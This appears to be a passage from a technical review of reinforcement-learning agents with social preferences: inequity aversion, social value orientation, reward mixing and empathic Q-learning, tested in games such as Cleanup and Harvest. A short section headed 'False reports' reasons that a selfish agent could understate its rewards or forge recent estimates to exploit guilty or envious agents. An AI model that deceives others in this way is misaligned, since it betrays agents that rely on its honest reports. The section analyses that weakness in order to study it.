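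The best weights were α = 5 and β = 0.05. Under the published formula, the guilt penalty, weighted by β, applies at every step while an agent is ahead, so even a small weight can add up to a large penalty. Suppose the trace keeps 95 per cent of its value at each step, and one agent eats an apple while nobody else eats anything. Its penalty is 0.05 in the first step, 0.0475 in the next, and so on, for a total of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the reward of 1 for the apple.

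Hughes and colleagues do not state the values of γ and λ, but two later papers that Hughes co-authored give values for similar agents. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, 2018) used traces that keep 97.5 per cent of their value in the same two games. Yang, Li and colleagues (*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, 2020) trained guilty agents for comparison with λ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99, which gives 94 per cent if they used the published formula. The table shows the penalty for being one apple ahead of all the other agents at β = 0.05.

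| Setting | Trace kept per step | Total guilt | Total guilt if later penalties count 1% less per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 94% | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Example above | 95% | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Wang, Hughes and colleagues | 97.5% | 2.00 | 1.44 |

The penalty was therefore probably about as large as the value of the apple. This also means that β = 0.05 cannot be compared with the weights Fehr and Schmidt estimated for people, which apply once to a final payoff.

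Guilt ends sooner if the others catch up. In the 95 per cent example, if each of the other four agents eats an apple ten steps later, the total guilt is only 0.4. A guilty agent therefore keeps more of the value of its apples when the others are eating too.

Envy is much stronger. With α = 5 and four other agents, a single rival's one-apple lead lowers an envious agent's subjective reward by 1.25 in the first step and by 25 in total, so the agent has a strong incentive to give up 1 point to fine a rival 50 points. In the one-shot model of Fehr and Schmidt, an envy weight of about 0.09 would be enough to justify punishment at that ratio in a group of five.

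### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a policy-gradient method. Each agent learned from 24 copies of itself playing in parallel. The researchers compared plain, selfish A3C agents with guilty agents and, separately, with envious ones.

The paper presents its main results as learning curves, not tables, so readers have to estimate the size of each effect from graphs. Yang and colleagues, for example, read off a score of about 250 for the guilty agents in Cleanup after 160 million steps. The scale is also uncertain, because the earlier version of the paper describes collective return both as a sum and as an average over players, while its formula divides the sum by the length of the episode.

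Selfish agents did badly in both games. Wang, Hughes and colleagues, who used a different training method, report that their selfish groups scored about zero in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. The Harvest score is what a group collects if everyone picks apples as fast as possible.

In Cleanup, guilt solved much of the problem. In groups of five guilty agents, two consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return without relying on fines. Hughes and colleagues explain that an agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning makes apples grow for the others to eat and so narrows its lead. Agents can quickly learn this connection through trial and error.

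This explanation doesn't fully account for the division of labour. An agent that only cleans never gets ahead of anyone, so it never incurs a guilt penalty and has no penalty to reduce by cleaning. The two cleaners must have eaten enough apples to incur the penalty occasionally, cleaned partly to produce apples for themselves, or continued a behaviour they had learned earlier in training.

Envy did not improve cooperation in Cleanup. An envious agent can fine those who eat more than it does, but the fine does not make cleaning more attractive to them. They can avoid the fine by eating less or staying out of range, neither of which removes waste from the river.

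In Harvest, the results were reversed. Making all five agents guilty brought only a small improvement. Hughes and colleagues suggest that guilt is a noisy signal in this game because an agent's lead depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly. Leaving an apple on the tree also doesn't immediately give another agent anything to eat.

Envy helped much more in Harvest, even with just one envious agent and four selfish ones. The envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and they learned to pick more slowly. The orchard lasted longer, and the group earned a higher collective return. Cooperation in this game requires only restraint, so a fine that discourages picking is enough.

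Fines can also stop agents from learning to be greedy. An agent that tries a new, greedier policy carries it out badly at first, so its early gains are small. If a fine exceeds these gains, the agent may drop the policy before getting good at it.

Protecting the orchard this way destroys 51 points of reward per hit, so eight hits destroy more than a greedy group would earn from the 400 apples it collects in an entire episode. Hughes and colleagues call the process "grossly inefficient" and compare it with experiments in which people lose large sums by punishing one another.

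Later work supports the idea that the two games call for different preferences. Wang, Hughes and colleagues let an evolutionary process select how agents responded to one another's rewards, instead of choosing α and β by hand. In Cleanup, a fairly simple response evolved, which they interpret as a bonus for seeing others rewarded. In Harvest, two large terms with opposite signs evolved, perhaps because agents also had to stop others from taking too much.

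Guilt worked less well in the small, two-agent Cleanup games of Yang and colleagues. Their guilty agents learned to earn rewards but competed for apples, and earned less than agents that had learned to reward each other for useful work. These games had no fining beam and lasted only 50 steps, and they used the guilt weight that had worked best in the five-agent game. The result is therefore weak evidence against guilt in general, but it shows that the same weight may not work in a different version of the game.

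### Giving and destroying apples

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether the two penalties produced behaviour that economists observe in people. In a typical dictator game, one person decides how much of a sum to give a stranger, and most people give 10 to 50 per cent although they gain nothing.

The agents played three variants in separate rooms, where they could affect each other only by pressing a button. In one, an agent that had all the apples could send its uneaten ones to the other room. In another, an agent with twice as many apples as its neighbour could create extra apples for the neighbour without reducing its own supply. In the third, the poorer agent could destroy all of the richer one's uneaten apples.

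Selfish agents had no reason to press the button in any of these games, and the A3C agents behaved accordingly. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often in the two giving games, including the one in which giving could only reduce their own reward. Envious agents destroyed their neighbour's apples and got nothing in return. This matches the model, but it also shows that envy can reduce total reward without encouraging cooperation. Envy was useful in Harvest because the apples agents left unpicked could seed new ones.

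### Penalties as early warnings

Inequity aversion changes both which outcomes agents prefer and when they receive feedback. A selfish learner in Harvest has trouble linking overpicking to the harm it causes because the harm appears so much later.

Guilt and envy change an agent's utility much sooner. An agent that takes more than the others loses utility through guilt while it is ahead. An envious agent loses utility while another is overharvesting, which gives it a reason to fine that agent near the time and place of the offence. Hughes and colleagues call this an "early warning system", because agents can learn to hold back without predicting how their actions will affect the orchard.

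To test this explanation, they delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup and the envy penalty in Harvest, and in both cases the benefit disappeared. The agents still received penalties for inequality, so the timing must matter as well as the amount.

However, a late guilt penalty can also discourage cleaning, because the agent may have stopped eating and started cleaning by the time the penalty arrives. The experiment therefore shows that badly timed penalties fail, but it doesn't separate the benefit of early feedback from the harm of misleading feedback. It also doesn't show how much of the original improvement came from faster feedback and how much from making selfish behaviour less rewarding.

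Wang, Hughes and colleagues had agents compare either the rewards each had recently received or the rewards each expected to receive soon. Comparing expected rewards generally led to worse and less stable results, probably because the comparison is of little use until agents have learned to make good predictions, whereas past rewards are available from the beginning.

Agents can also deplete a shared resource without any inequality to warn them. If five agents strip an orchard at the same pace, their rewards stay equal and none of them incurs a guilt or envy penalty. An agent that finds a dense patch of apples, however, may incur a guilt penalty even though its picking does no lasting harm. Inequality is a useful signal in these games when the agents that cause the damage also get ahead of the others.

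### How many cooperators guilt requires

In an appendix, Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt sustains cooperation only when the share of cooperators is large enough. They swap the usual symbols there, using α for guilt and β for envy. If we return to the usual notation, the Schelling curves from the first section show why there is a threshold.

Suppose that k of an agent's N − 1 companions cooperate. If the agent defects, it earns D(k), and each cooperator earns C(k − 1), because each has k − 1 other cooperators alongside it. The agent feels guilt towards these k cooperators but not towards other defectors, who earn the same as it does. Its utility is

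D(k) − β × k/(N − 1) × [D(k) − C(k − 1)]

If the agent cooperates instead, it earns C(k). It feels no guilt, since nobody is behind it. Without envy, cooperation is therefore the better choice if

β × k/(N − 1) × [D(k) − C(k − 1)] > D(k) − C(k)

In one five-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator's payoff rises in equal steps from 0 to 3 as the number of other cooperators increases, and a defector's rises from 1 to 4. Defecting always earns the agent 1 more than cooperating and puts it 1.75 ahead of each cooperator. With β = 0.8, guilt outweighs the extra point if at least three of the other four cooperate. If only two do, the guilt is 0.7, so defecting is still better. With β below about 0.57, guilt doesn't outweigh the extra point even if all four others cooperate.

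This argument is only a rough guide to Cleanup. It applies guilt once, to the return from a whole episode, where a weight of 0.05 would have almost no effect. The trained agents are penalized repeatedly as the traces fade, so the formula's threshold does not give the number of guilty agents needed in the game.

It also assumes that cooperators all earn the same as each other, and that defectors do too. In the successful Cleanup groups, two agents did much of the cleaning, which let the others spend more time eating. If eating without cleaning counts as defection, a group can do well while most of its members defect. A group's success in Cleanup depends on whether enough cleaning gets done, and the number of agents following a "cooperative" policy does not determine that.

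Finally, a threshold only gives the conditions under which an agent would want to keep cooperating. As in the Stag Hunt, a group of learners that starts below the threshold may never reach it.

### Whether guilty agents are exploitable

Hughes and colleagues called their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation failed in mixed groups, but that failure does not show who gained from it. They are also inconsistent about how uniform the group must be, since elsewhere they require only "sufficiently many" guilty agents.

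The penalty seems likely to limit exploitation, because a guilty agent feels no guilt towards a selfish agent that is ahead of it. If it cleans while selfish agents eat all the apples, it loses its lead and with it the incentive to help them. Because it can observe everyone's traces, it could learn to clean when it is ahead and stop when it falls behind, a form of conditional cooperation. If all the guilty agents stopped, cooperation would collapse.

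Selfish agents can also free-ride, because guilty agents still feel guilt towards one another. Suppose a group has three guilty agents and two selfish ones. A guilty agent that has eaten more than the other two guilty agents has a reason to clean so that they can catch up. The selfish agents can eat the new apples too, although the guilty agent doesn't care about helping them. The selfish agents might then earn more than the cleaners, with everyone still earning more than the zero they would get if nobody cleaned.

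Strict exploitation is more plausible in Harvest than in Cleanup, but a guilty agent that left apples for greedy ones would soon earn less than them and no longer have a reason to hold back. It could still lose out if its policy adapted too slowly, or if it first met a selfish agent after training and so had never learned to respond to one.

A single envious agent can protect the orchard among four selfish agents, but it loses reward with every fine it issues and may spend time policing that it could have spent eating. The selfish agents benefit from the surviving trees as long as they avoid being fined. The Harvest curves show only group measures, so it is unclear whether the envious agent earns more than it would have by harvesting as greedily as the others.

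## Later inequity-averse agents

The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues compare raw rewards, even when some agents have better opportunities than others. They also need to see everyone's rewards, and they benefit from a partner's success only if it closes a gap. Later researchers changed the reward formula to fix these problems. They almost always tested their agents with others of the same kind, so there is little direct evidence of how a selfish agent would fare in these groups.

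### Social value orientation

Instead of separate weights for envy and guilt, an agent can have a target for how its own reward should compare with the others'. Psychologists call a person's preferred division of outcomes between self and others their social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it to this field as an angle:

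θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent with the target angle θ* learns from

U = own reward − v × |θ* − θ|

where v sets the strength of the preference. As in the original inequity-averse agents, the rewards in the angle are fading traces. If the agent and the others earn the same, the angle is 45°. If the agent has 3 and the others average 1, it is about 18°, and in the reverse case about 72°. An agent with a 45° target pays the same penalty in both cases, as if its envy and guilt were equally strong. Only the ratio matters, so a lead of 30 to 10 costs no more than a lead of 3 to 1.

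A 90° target is met when the others earn everything. McKee and colleagues call agents with a 0° target selfish, but the formula makes them slightly spiteful, because they lose utility whenever the others earn anything.

Mohamed and colleagues use the same name for a different formula, which adds to the agent's reward a weighted sum of its own trace and the others' average trace. That sum grows when everyone earns more, whereas the penalty above depends only on how the rewards are divided.

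McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew a new group of five for each episode. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around an average. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same reward, and 0 means one agent earned all of it.

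| Target angles | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Wanting equal rewards hardly helped in Cleanup, where rewards are already equal when nobody eats. In the 90° populations, most agents worked for the others and a few collected nearly all the apples.

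McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the varied populations' good results. But their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because they trained no population in which every agent had a 75° target. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and varied populations, the difference was small compared with the variation between populations. The improvement in Cleanup may instead come from agents whose targets are strongly altruistic but still include some apples for themselves.

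The 0° agents played only among themselves. The closest evidence on free-riding comes from one population in each game whose targets varied, with an average of 75°. Agents with lower targets earned more relative to their groupmates in both games, and in Cleanup they also cleaned less.

### Unequal roles

Equal rewards are a poor target when agents differ in what they can earn. *Fairness over Equality*, published in February 2026, calls a social dilemma asymmetric if any of the payoffs for mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting or being exploited differs between agents. In one example, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but the second has a prior conviction and gets five extra years whatever happens. Each prisoner's payoff is the negative of their years in prison.

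| Asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| First defects | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

The first prisoner is always ahead of the second. Cooperating adds one year to its sentence but shrinks its lead by three years, whatever the second prisoner does. If its guilt weight is above 1/3, it cooperates even with a defector. The second prisoner is always behind and can narrow the gap by defecting, so envy adds to its motive to defect.

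If the first cooperates and the second defects, the second gets −5, better than its −6 under mutual cooperation, and the first gets −3, worse than its −2 under mutual defection. This is exploitation in the strict sense, and a purely selfish second prisoner would also defect. A guilty agent has some protection in a symmetric game because its guilt ends once it falls behind, but an agent with a built-in lead loses that protection.

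*Fairness over Equality* corrects the comparison by placing each agent's trace e on a scale from its own lowest value so far to its highest:

ê = (e − lowest e) / (highest e − lowest e)

The inequity-averse reward then becomes

uᵢ = rᵢ − φᵢα/(N − 1) × Σ max(êⱼ − êᵢ, 0) − φᵢβ/(N − 1) × Σ max(êᵢ − êⱼ, 0)

The factor φᵢ lets a designer give stronger social preferences to agents with more influence over the environment. For social value orientation, the correction computes the angle from the rescaled traces and multiplies the strength v by φᵢ.

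On this scale, each prisoner's four outcomes run from 0 to 1. A prisoner who cooperates with a defector is at 0 while the defector is at 1, so the cooperator no longer incurs any guilt. But the scale reflects what an agent has experienced, which may differ from what it could achieve. For example, a cleaner that has never had more than one apple would count as fully successful whenever it gets one.

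The last change limits what each agent observes directly to the rescaled traces of the agents it can see. For an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by any agent in view. Information about rewards therefore still spreads between agents, but no agent needs constant access to every other agent's rewards.

The experiments used two games, Coins with two agents and the time-out version of Harvest with ten. In Coins, each agent has its own colour. An agent gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. In one variant of each game, half the agents earned 0.5 per item and the other half 1.5. In other variants, some agents in Harvest had a wider beam, or the choice of which coins appeared next favoured one agent in Coins.

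All agents were independent Q-learners. The baselines were plain selfish learners, the original inequity aversion and social value orientation with a 45° target, each with ten training runs per setting. The paper shows the results as learning curves:

- In Coins with unequal rewards, plain learners took coins of both colours and their average return fell to zero. The original inequity aversion helped somewhat, while agents with the corrected version learned to collect only their own coins.
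- In Harvest with unequal rewards, the original inequity aversion made the low-reward agents stop moving, and the high-reward agents took the remaining apples.
- With the original social value orientation, low-reward agents in Harvest targeted the high-reward ones with the beam, which narrowed the gap. The corrected version removed this pattern.

The comparison introduces all three changes at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The designers also set φ by hand. In Harvest, for example, the inequity-averse agents had φ = 6 if they had an advantage and 4 otherwise, which requires knowing in advance who has the advantage. The experiments kept the selfish learners in separate groups and never placed one among the fair agents.

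### Estimating rewards from behaviour

The agents of Mohamed and colleagues, described earlier, apply a model of their own reward to what they see others do. In their October 2026 paper, they used these estimates for inequity aversion as well as for simple benevolence. For each other agent j, agent i calculates

xᵢⱼ = trace of j's estimated rewards + c × value of j's situation

Here c is a constant that puts the two terms on the same scale. The value comes from agent i's estimate of the return it would get in j's position. Agent i then compares these x values to compute its envy and guilt penalties, using its true rewards for its own trace.

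The second term, the look-ahead, corrects a misleading comparison in Cleanup. An agent that has just cleaned the river has earned nothing recently, so it appears far behind one that has just eaten. But apples will soon grow, and the look-ahead counts the reward the cleaner can expect. Without it, a strong guilt penalty can make agents stop eating altogether.

The table gives the collective return in Cleanup, with the poorest agent's return in parentheses. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

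| Agents in the group | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 373 (48) | 248 (5) | 313 (5) |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 820 (216) | 964 (96) | 345 (11) |
| Inequity aversion, estimates and look-ahead | 664 (160) | 1,353 (252) | 1,006 (100) |

With five agents, the group using estimates also shared the work well. Its two poorest members did 51 per cent of the cleaning, compared with 40 per cent under an equal split.

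The agents using estimated rewards probably outperformed those with true rewards because of the look-ahead, not the estimates themselves. Only the agents using estimates had look-ahead in this comparison, and in the five-agent game it doubled their collective return. Without it, they would have fallen well short of the others.

The look-ahead also works poorly when agents see little of the map. These agents could see all of it. With only the standard game's small window and no memory, agents using estimated rewards and the look-ahead had a collective return of zero in Cleanup, compared with 111 without the look-ahead. Agents given the true rewards also got zero with the look-ahead, but 573 without it. The reward estimates remained accurate, so the problem was judging another agent's prospects from a small, unfamiliar part of the map.

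Inequity aversion did poorly in Harvest with seven agents, even with the full view. Plain PPO agents had a collective return of 211. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards averaged −1,935. Only the fining beam can cause such a loss, and the huge variation between runs suggests that a few runs account for most of it. Inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards reached 271, but the poorest agent earned almost nothing.

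In the lever-and-door game, five inequity-averse agents reached the maximum return of 17 per episode without seeing each other's rewards. The same three agents pulled the lever at a loss every time, while the other two left and collected 10 each. To spread the work more evenly, Mohamed and colleagues had each agent record everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and reduced an agent's positive rewards if its returns had been ahead of the others'. The agents then shared the lever in all eight runs. The poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.3, but the group's return fell to 13.1 because the agents failed to coordinate on who should pull each time.

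As in the other studies, the selfish PPO agents trained separately, so these results don't show whether a selfish agent could exploit the others.

### False reports

None of these studies tests whether an agent could gain by misreporting its rewards, but the formulas suggest that it could. Outside a simulation, agents would have to report their own rewards, and a selfish agent would have a reason to understate them.

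Suppose a guilty agent has a trace of 2 and a selfish agent has a trace of 6 but reports 0. The guilty agent is 4 behind but appears to be 2 ahead, so it incurs a penalty. It may learn to eat less, which leaves more for the selfish agent. A constant report of 0 would not teach it to clean, because cleaning would never reduce the apparent gap. To get the guilty agent to clean, the selfish agent would have to report higher earnings after each spell of cleaning. Underreporting could also help the selfish agent avoid fines from envious agents.

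The rescaling in *Fairness over Equality* limits the size of such a lie, since every reported value is between 0 and 1. But its agents also pass on estimates of other agents and prefer the most recent estimates, so a liar could put a recent timestamp on a false estimate and mislead its neighbours about an agent they cannot see.

Estimating rewards from behaviour discourages lying, because an agent may have to leave apples uneaten to look poor. But a dishonest agent could still falsify its observations and actions if it supplied them itself.

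An agent can also be better off than it looks without deceiving the others. In the Cleanup experiment where two agents valued apples more than the others did, those two earned about twice the return of the rest, even when the others could see the true rewards. Better information alone would therefore not have corrected the difference.

### Rewarding a larger total

Suppose two agents earn 5 each, and one of them can raise the other's return to 9 without lowering its own. If the agent's utility depends only on its own return, envy and guilt, it has no reason to do so, because its utility would fall if its envy weight is positive and stay at 5 if the weight is zero.

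Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for the other's return with concern for equality. The paper appeared online in July 2026 but has the header of a 2022 conference, and its baselines date from 2018 or earlier. For two agents with positive returns, the utility is

U = [(1 − w) × own return^ρ + w × partner's return^ρ]^(1/ρ)

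where w is the prosocial weight. The formula is the constant elasticity of substitution function from economics. At ρ = 1, it reduces to the simple reward mixing of Peysakhovich and Lerer. As ρ falls, the lower of the two returns counts for more, and for very large negative values the utility approaches the lower return alone. The paper describes ρ = 0 as indifference to inequality, but the formula gives that at ρ = 1.

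With w = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the values used in Cleanup, the agent's utility is 5 when both agents earn 5. If the partner's return rises to 9, the agent's utility rises to 7.6, so the agent has a reason to help even though this makes their returns unequal.

The agents apply this formula to the rewards each player later collects in the recorded episode, so an agent that cleans can get credit for apples its partner eats afterwards. These are rewards the players actually received, unlike the forecasts that worked poorly for Wang, Hughes and colleagues.

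Wei and colleagues compared their agents with three baselines: selfish agents, utilitarian agents that learned from the average reward, and inequity-averse agents. They trained all of them with advantage actor-critic. The main test was a two-player version of Cleanup in which the cleaning beam failed half the time, with ten runs per method. The table shows totals for a 1,000-step episode, converted from the paper's averages per time step.

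| Method | Collective return | Cleaning actions | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 300 | 9 of 10 |
| Utilitarian | 180 | 280 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity-averse | 140 | 170 | 2 of 10 |
| Selfish | 120 | 180 | 0 of 10 |

The utilitarian pairs cleaned almost as much as the altruistic and fair ones, but one agent did all the work and the pair earned 42 per cent less. When the beam worked reliably, both agents cleaned in only six of the ten runs with the combined preference.

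Wei and colleagues then varied the two parts of the preference, the prosocial weight and ρ. A higher prosocial weight led to more cleaning, but at the highest weights both rewards and work became very unequal. A lower ρ divided the cleaning more evenly and left the total about the same.

In a two-player Harvest, agents with the combined preference earned about 720 per episode, compared with 580 for the utilitarian agents, 490 for the selfish ones and 430 for the inequity-averse ones. This is weaker evidence than the Cleanup result because Wei and colleagues used only one random seed, the same for every method. The selfish agents earned almost equal amounts while they depleted the orchard, so a preference for equality had little to correct. In a five-player version, even a very strong preference for equality did not fully prevent the decline.

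Inequity aversion may be at a disadvantage in such small groups, as it was in the two-agent Cleanup games of Yang and colleagues.

Wei and colleagues did not test their agents against a selfish partner, and a weight of 0.7 could make them vulnerable to one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the first section, an agent with w = 0.7 and plain reward mixing cooperates with a defector. With ρ = 0.2 it defects, because cooperating would leave it with no reward and a utility of 0.67, compared with 1 for defecting. It still cooperates with a cooperator, so the preference for fairness produces conditional cooperation.

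This protection is fragile. With ρ = 0.6, the value used in Harvest, the agent cooperates with the defector again. Adding 1 to every payoff has the same effect even at ρ = 0.2, because the agent no longer ends up with zero. Wei and colleagues also report that their agents tend not to punish free riders, so the fining beam would do little to deter a selfish partner.

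## Empathic Q-learning and the reduction of harm

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) aimed to stop an agent from harming bystanders while it does its own job, whereas the methods described so far were meant to help a group cooperate. A designer who rewards a robot for cleaning a room may forget to penalize it for vacuuming the cat, and nobody can list every such accident in advance. They proposed that the robot judge the cat's situation by imagining itself in the cat's place, an idea they took from the golden rule.

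The bystander can be a person, an animal or another machine. The robot doesn't need to know how the bystander learns or what its rewards are, but the method assumes that the same things are good or bad for both.

### The swapped state

A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(x, a), of the return from taking action a in situation x. After each step, it moves this estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, where γ is the discount factor.

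Empathic DQN, named after the deep Q-network that learns these estimates, trains two networks. One learns ordinary selfish values, and the other learns the empathic values that the agent uses to choose its actions. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent acts, receives a reward r and observes the new situation x′.
2. It moves the selfish estimate towards r + γ max Q(x′, a).
3. The program constructs x″, a version of x′ in which the two agents have swapped places.
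4. The selfish network estimates how well the agent would do from x″, by its own standards.
5. The agent moves its empathic estimate towards a blend of the two values:

s × [r + γ max Q(x′, a)] + (1 − s) × γ max Q(x″, a)

The selfishness weight s (β in the paper) is 1 for an ordinary DQN and 0 for an agent that considers only the other's position. Suppose one action is worth 10 to the agent and leaves the other in a position worth 2, while a second action is worth 8 and leaves the other in a position worth 9. Ignoring the discount, an agent with s = 0.5 values them at 6 and 8.5 and picks the second. An agent picks the first only if s is above 0.78.

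Both values in the blend come from the selfish network, so the empathic estimate covers how the next action affects the other agent but leaves out any help the agent could give several steps later.

### The robot and the cat

In the first experiment, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns a reward of 1 for every time step it keeps running, up to 500 steps. When the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. If the cat harms the robot, the episode ends, and if the robot harms the cat, the cat leaves the room. Bussmann and colleagues trained robots with different values of s, and an ordinary DQN that lost 100 points for harming the cat. They ran each method five times and reported the results as learning curves.

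Robots with a lower s harmed the cat less often, as did the robot with the built-in penalty. They also learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, although they eventually found ways to survive without harming the cat. The cat is the only danger in the room, so a robot that gets rid of it is safe for the rest of the episode. The harm is therefore more than an accident, because a selfish robot benefits from it even though its reward has no term for the cat.

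The published pseudocode doesn't cover what happens once the cat has left and the robot has nobody to swap places with. For the method to discourage harm, the program presumably gives that outcome a low value, like the end of the robot's own episode.

### Sharing batteries

In the second experiment, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1, and each later one is worth 0.1 less than the one before. If one agent takes all nine, it earns 5.4, but if the two split them five and four, they earn 7.4 in total.

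Bussmann and colleagues measured equality as twice the smaller of the two returns divided by their sum, which gives 1 for equal returns and 0 if one agent gets everything. Equality was highest at s = 0.5. Selfish robots took most of the batteries, but at s = 0.25 the robot got fewer than the human, who wasn't trying to collect them.

Equality doesn't show how much the human gained, because two agents with one battery each get the same score as two with four each. The robot also overestimates how much the human will gain from the batteries it leaves behind. It values the human's position by the best return the robot itself could get from there, but the human wanders at random and may miss most of the batteries.

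Neither the cat nor the human learned, so neither could discover that the robot gives way and take advantage of it. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether empathic agents can resist exploitation.

### When the other agent wants something else

Bussmann and colleagues hand-coded the step that swaps the agents. The robot sees only a five-by-five area, but the program constructs the cat's view even when the cat is outside that area, so the method uses information that a real robot wouldn't have. It also handles only one other agent. For several agents, they suggest averaging the estimated values, or using the lowest to protect whoever is worst off.

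The golden rule fails when two agents have different needs. A robot that earns reward by plugging itself into a wall socket will estimate that a cat next to the socket is well off too. It can also overlook harms it never suffers. If the robot doesn't need water, for example, it has no reason to leave the cat's bowl upright.

As one remedy, Bussmann and colleagues suggest sharing only negative rewards, since physical damage is bad for many kinds of agent. They also suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss. This would correct honest mistakes, but a selfish agent could send false signals to get its way.

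### Rescues that need a detour

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu et al., 2025) tested Empathic DQN in six small grid worlds based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child trapped inside. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vat next to it, and four of the layouts have a person trapped in one. An agent that enters a vat stays trapped until the episode ends, so it can learn from its own experience that being trapped is bad.

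Empathic DQN freed people who were close to its shortest route, but it did poorly when a rescue required a detour. It also smashed empty vats to take shortcuts. A rescue is weak evidence of concern in these worlds, since in one layout a purely selfish DQN freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes because the vat was in its way.

Tong and colleagues conclude that the method's empathy isn't strong enough, but the update rule suggests a more specific explanation. The empathic estimate ignores help the agent could give later, and none of the agent's moves improves the trapped person's position until it is next to the vat, so nothing draws it there. This weakness would have mattered less in the two original experiments, where the robot could harm the cat or take a battery in a single step.

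Their own agent learns values for many randomly generated reward functions and uses them to estimate how much an action improves the other agent's prospects, on average, compared with doing nothing. The two agents don't need to have the same goal, since being able to move around helps with most goals. The estimated improvement becomes part of the agent's reward, so ordinary Q-learning also credits the steps that lead to a rescue. The agent freed the trapped person in more than 99 per cent of episodes in all four layouts. However, the trapped person never moves, so these tests don't involve exploitation either.

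### Inferring the other agent's reward

An agent can also infer what another wants from its behaviour, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a network to predict the other agent's actions and treated its scores for those actions as Q-values. They then worked backwards to the rewards:

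inferred reward = Q(x, a) − γ max Q(x′, a′)

From these, they estimated how much the other agent gains or loses from particular events, such as eating a pellet or taking a step. They rescaled the estimates so that their absolute values had the same sum as those of the learner's own rewards. The learner then trained on

s × own reward + (1 − s) × inferred reward

An earlier method, *Be Considerate* (2021), also combined the agents' rewards, but the user had to fix the weights and supply a set of possible reward functions for the others. The sympathy framework adjusts s at every step:

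s = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

Here ρ measures how much better the new situation is for the other agent than for the learner, divided by the largest gap in either direction that any available action would produce. The setting c controls how strongly s responds to ρ. The value of s is 0.5 when both agents are equally well off, higher when the other agent is better off, and lower when it is worse off.

Senadeera and colleagues tested this in a version of Pacman, in which the other agent can do harm. The learner controls Pacman and gets a reward of 10 for each pellet it eats and 100 for eating them all. It loses 500 if the ghost catches it. The ghost chases Pacman with probability 0.8 at each move and otherwise moves at random. Eating a power pellet temporarily lets Pacman harm the ghost, for a reward of 50.

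Sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than selfish Pacman and also won more games. Senadeera and colleagues suggest that sympathetic Pacman's strategy was simpler to learn, since it could avoid the ghost at all times. In the smallest maze with c = 1, s averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost and 0.86 when the ghost killed Pacman. If the learner predicts the results of its actions correctly, ρ cannot exceed 1, so s cannot exceed 0.73. The second figure is above this limit, so the predictions were probably inaccurate in these situations.

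An agent that adds an attacker's reward to its own gets credit for being attacked. In the smallest maze, the inferred reward for killing Pacman was only 28, far too little to offset Pacman's loss of 500. But if the method had correctly inferred that a ghost cared only about killing, killing would be worth 661 to the ghost after rescaling, the sum of all Pacman's reward weights. Pacman would then gain about 80 from its own death at s = 0.5 but lose about 337 at s = 0.86, so in this case the adjustable weight would protect it.

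That weight depends on which agent is better off, not on how the other agent has behaved. For example, a ghost that has just chased Pacman gets extra consideration as soon as a power pellet makes it vulnerable.

### Translating one agent's goals into another's

Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, an agent that walks from A to B may like B or dislike A. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues, 2023) reduces this ambiguity by assuming that each thing the other agent values corresponds to something the learner values about as much. In the paper's example, a person who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand someone's enjoyment of liquorice by imagining that the other person is eating chocolate.

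An "imagination network" does this translation. It takes the situation as the other agent observes it and changes it until the learner's Q-network would choose the action the other agent took. Training penalizes unnecessary changes, so walls usually remain walls while the other agent's pellets turn into the learner's. The learner's Q-network then estimates action values for the translated situation, and the method infers the other agent's rewards from these values.

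This partly relaxes the golden rule. The two agents can have different goals, but the method still uses the learner's own values to estimate how much the other agent values its goals. It works poorly if the other agent's goals are more complex than the learner's or have no counterpart among them. It also needs access to the other agent's observations and actions, and a separate imagination network for each additional agent.

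### Consideration for an attacker

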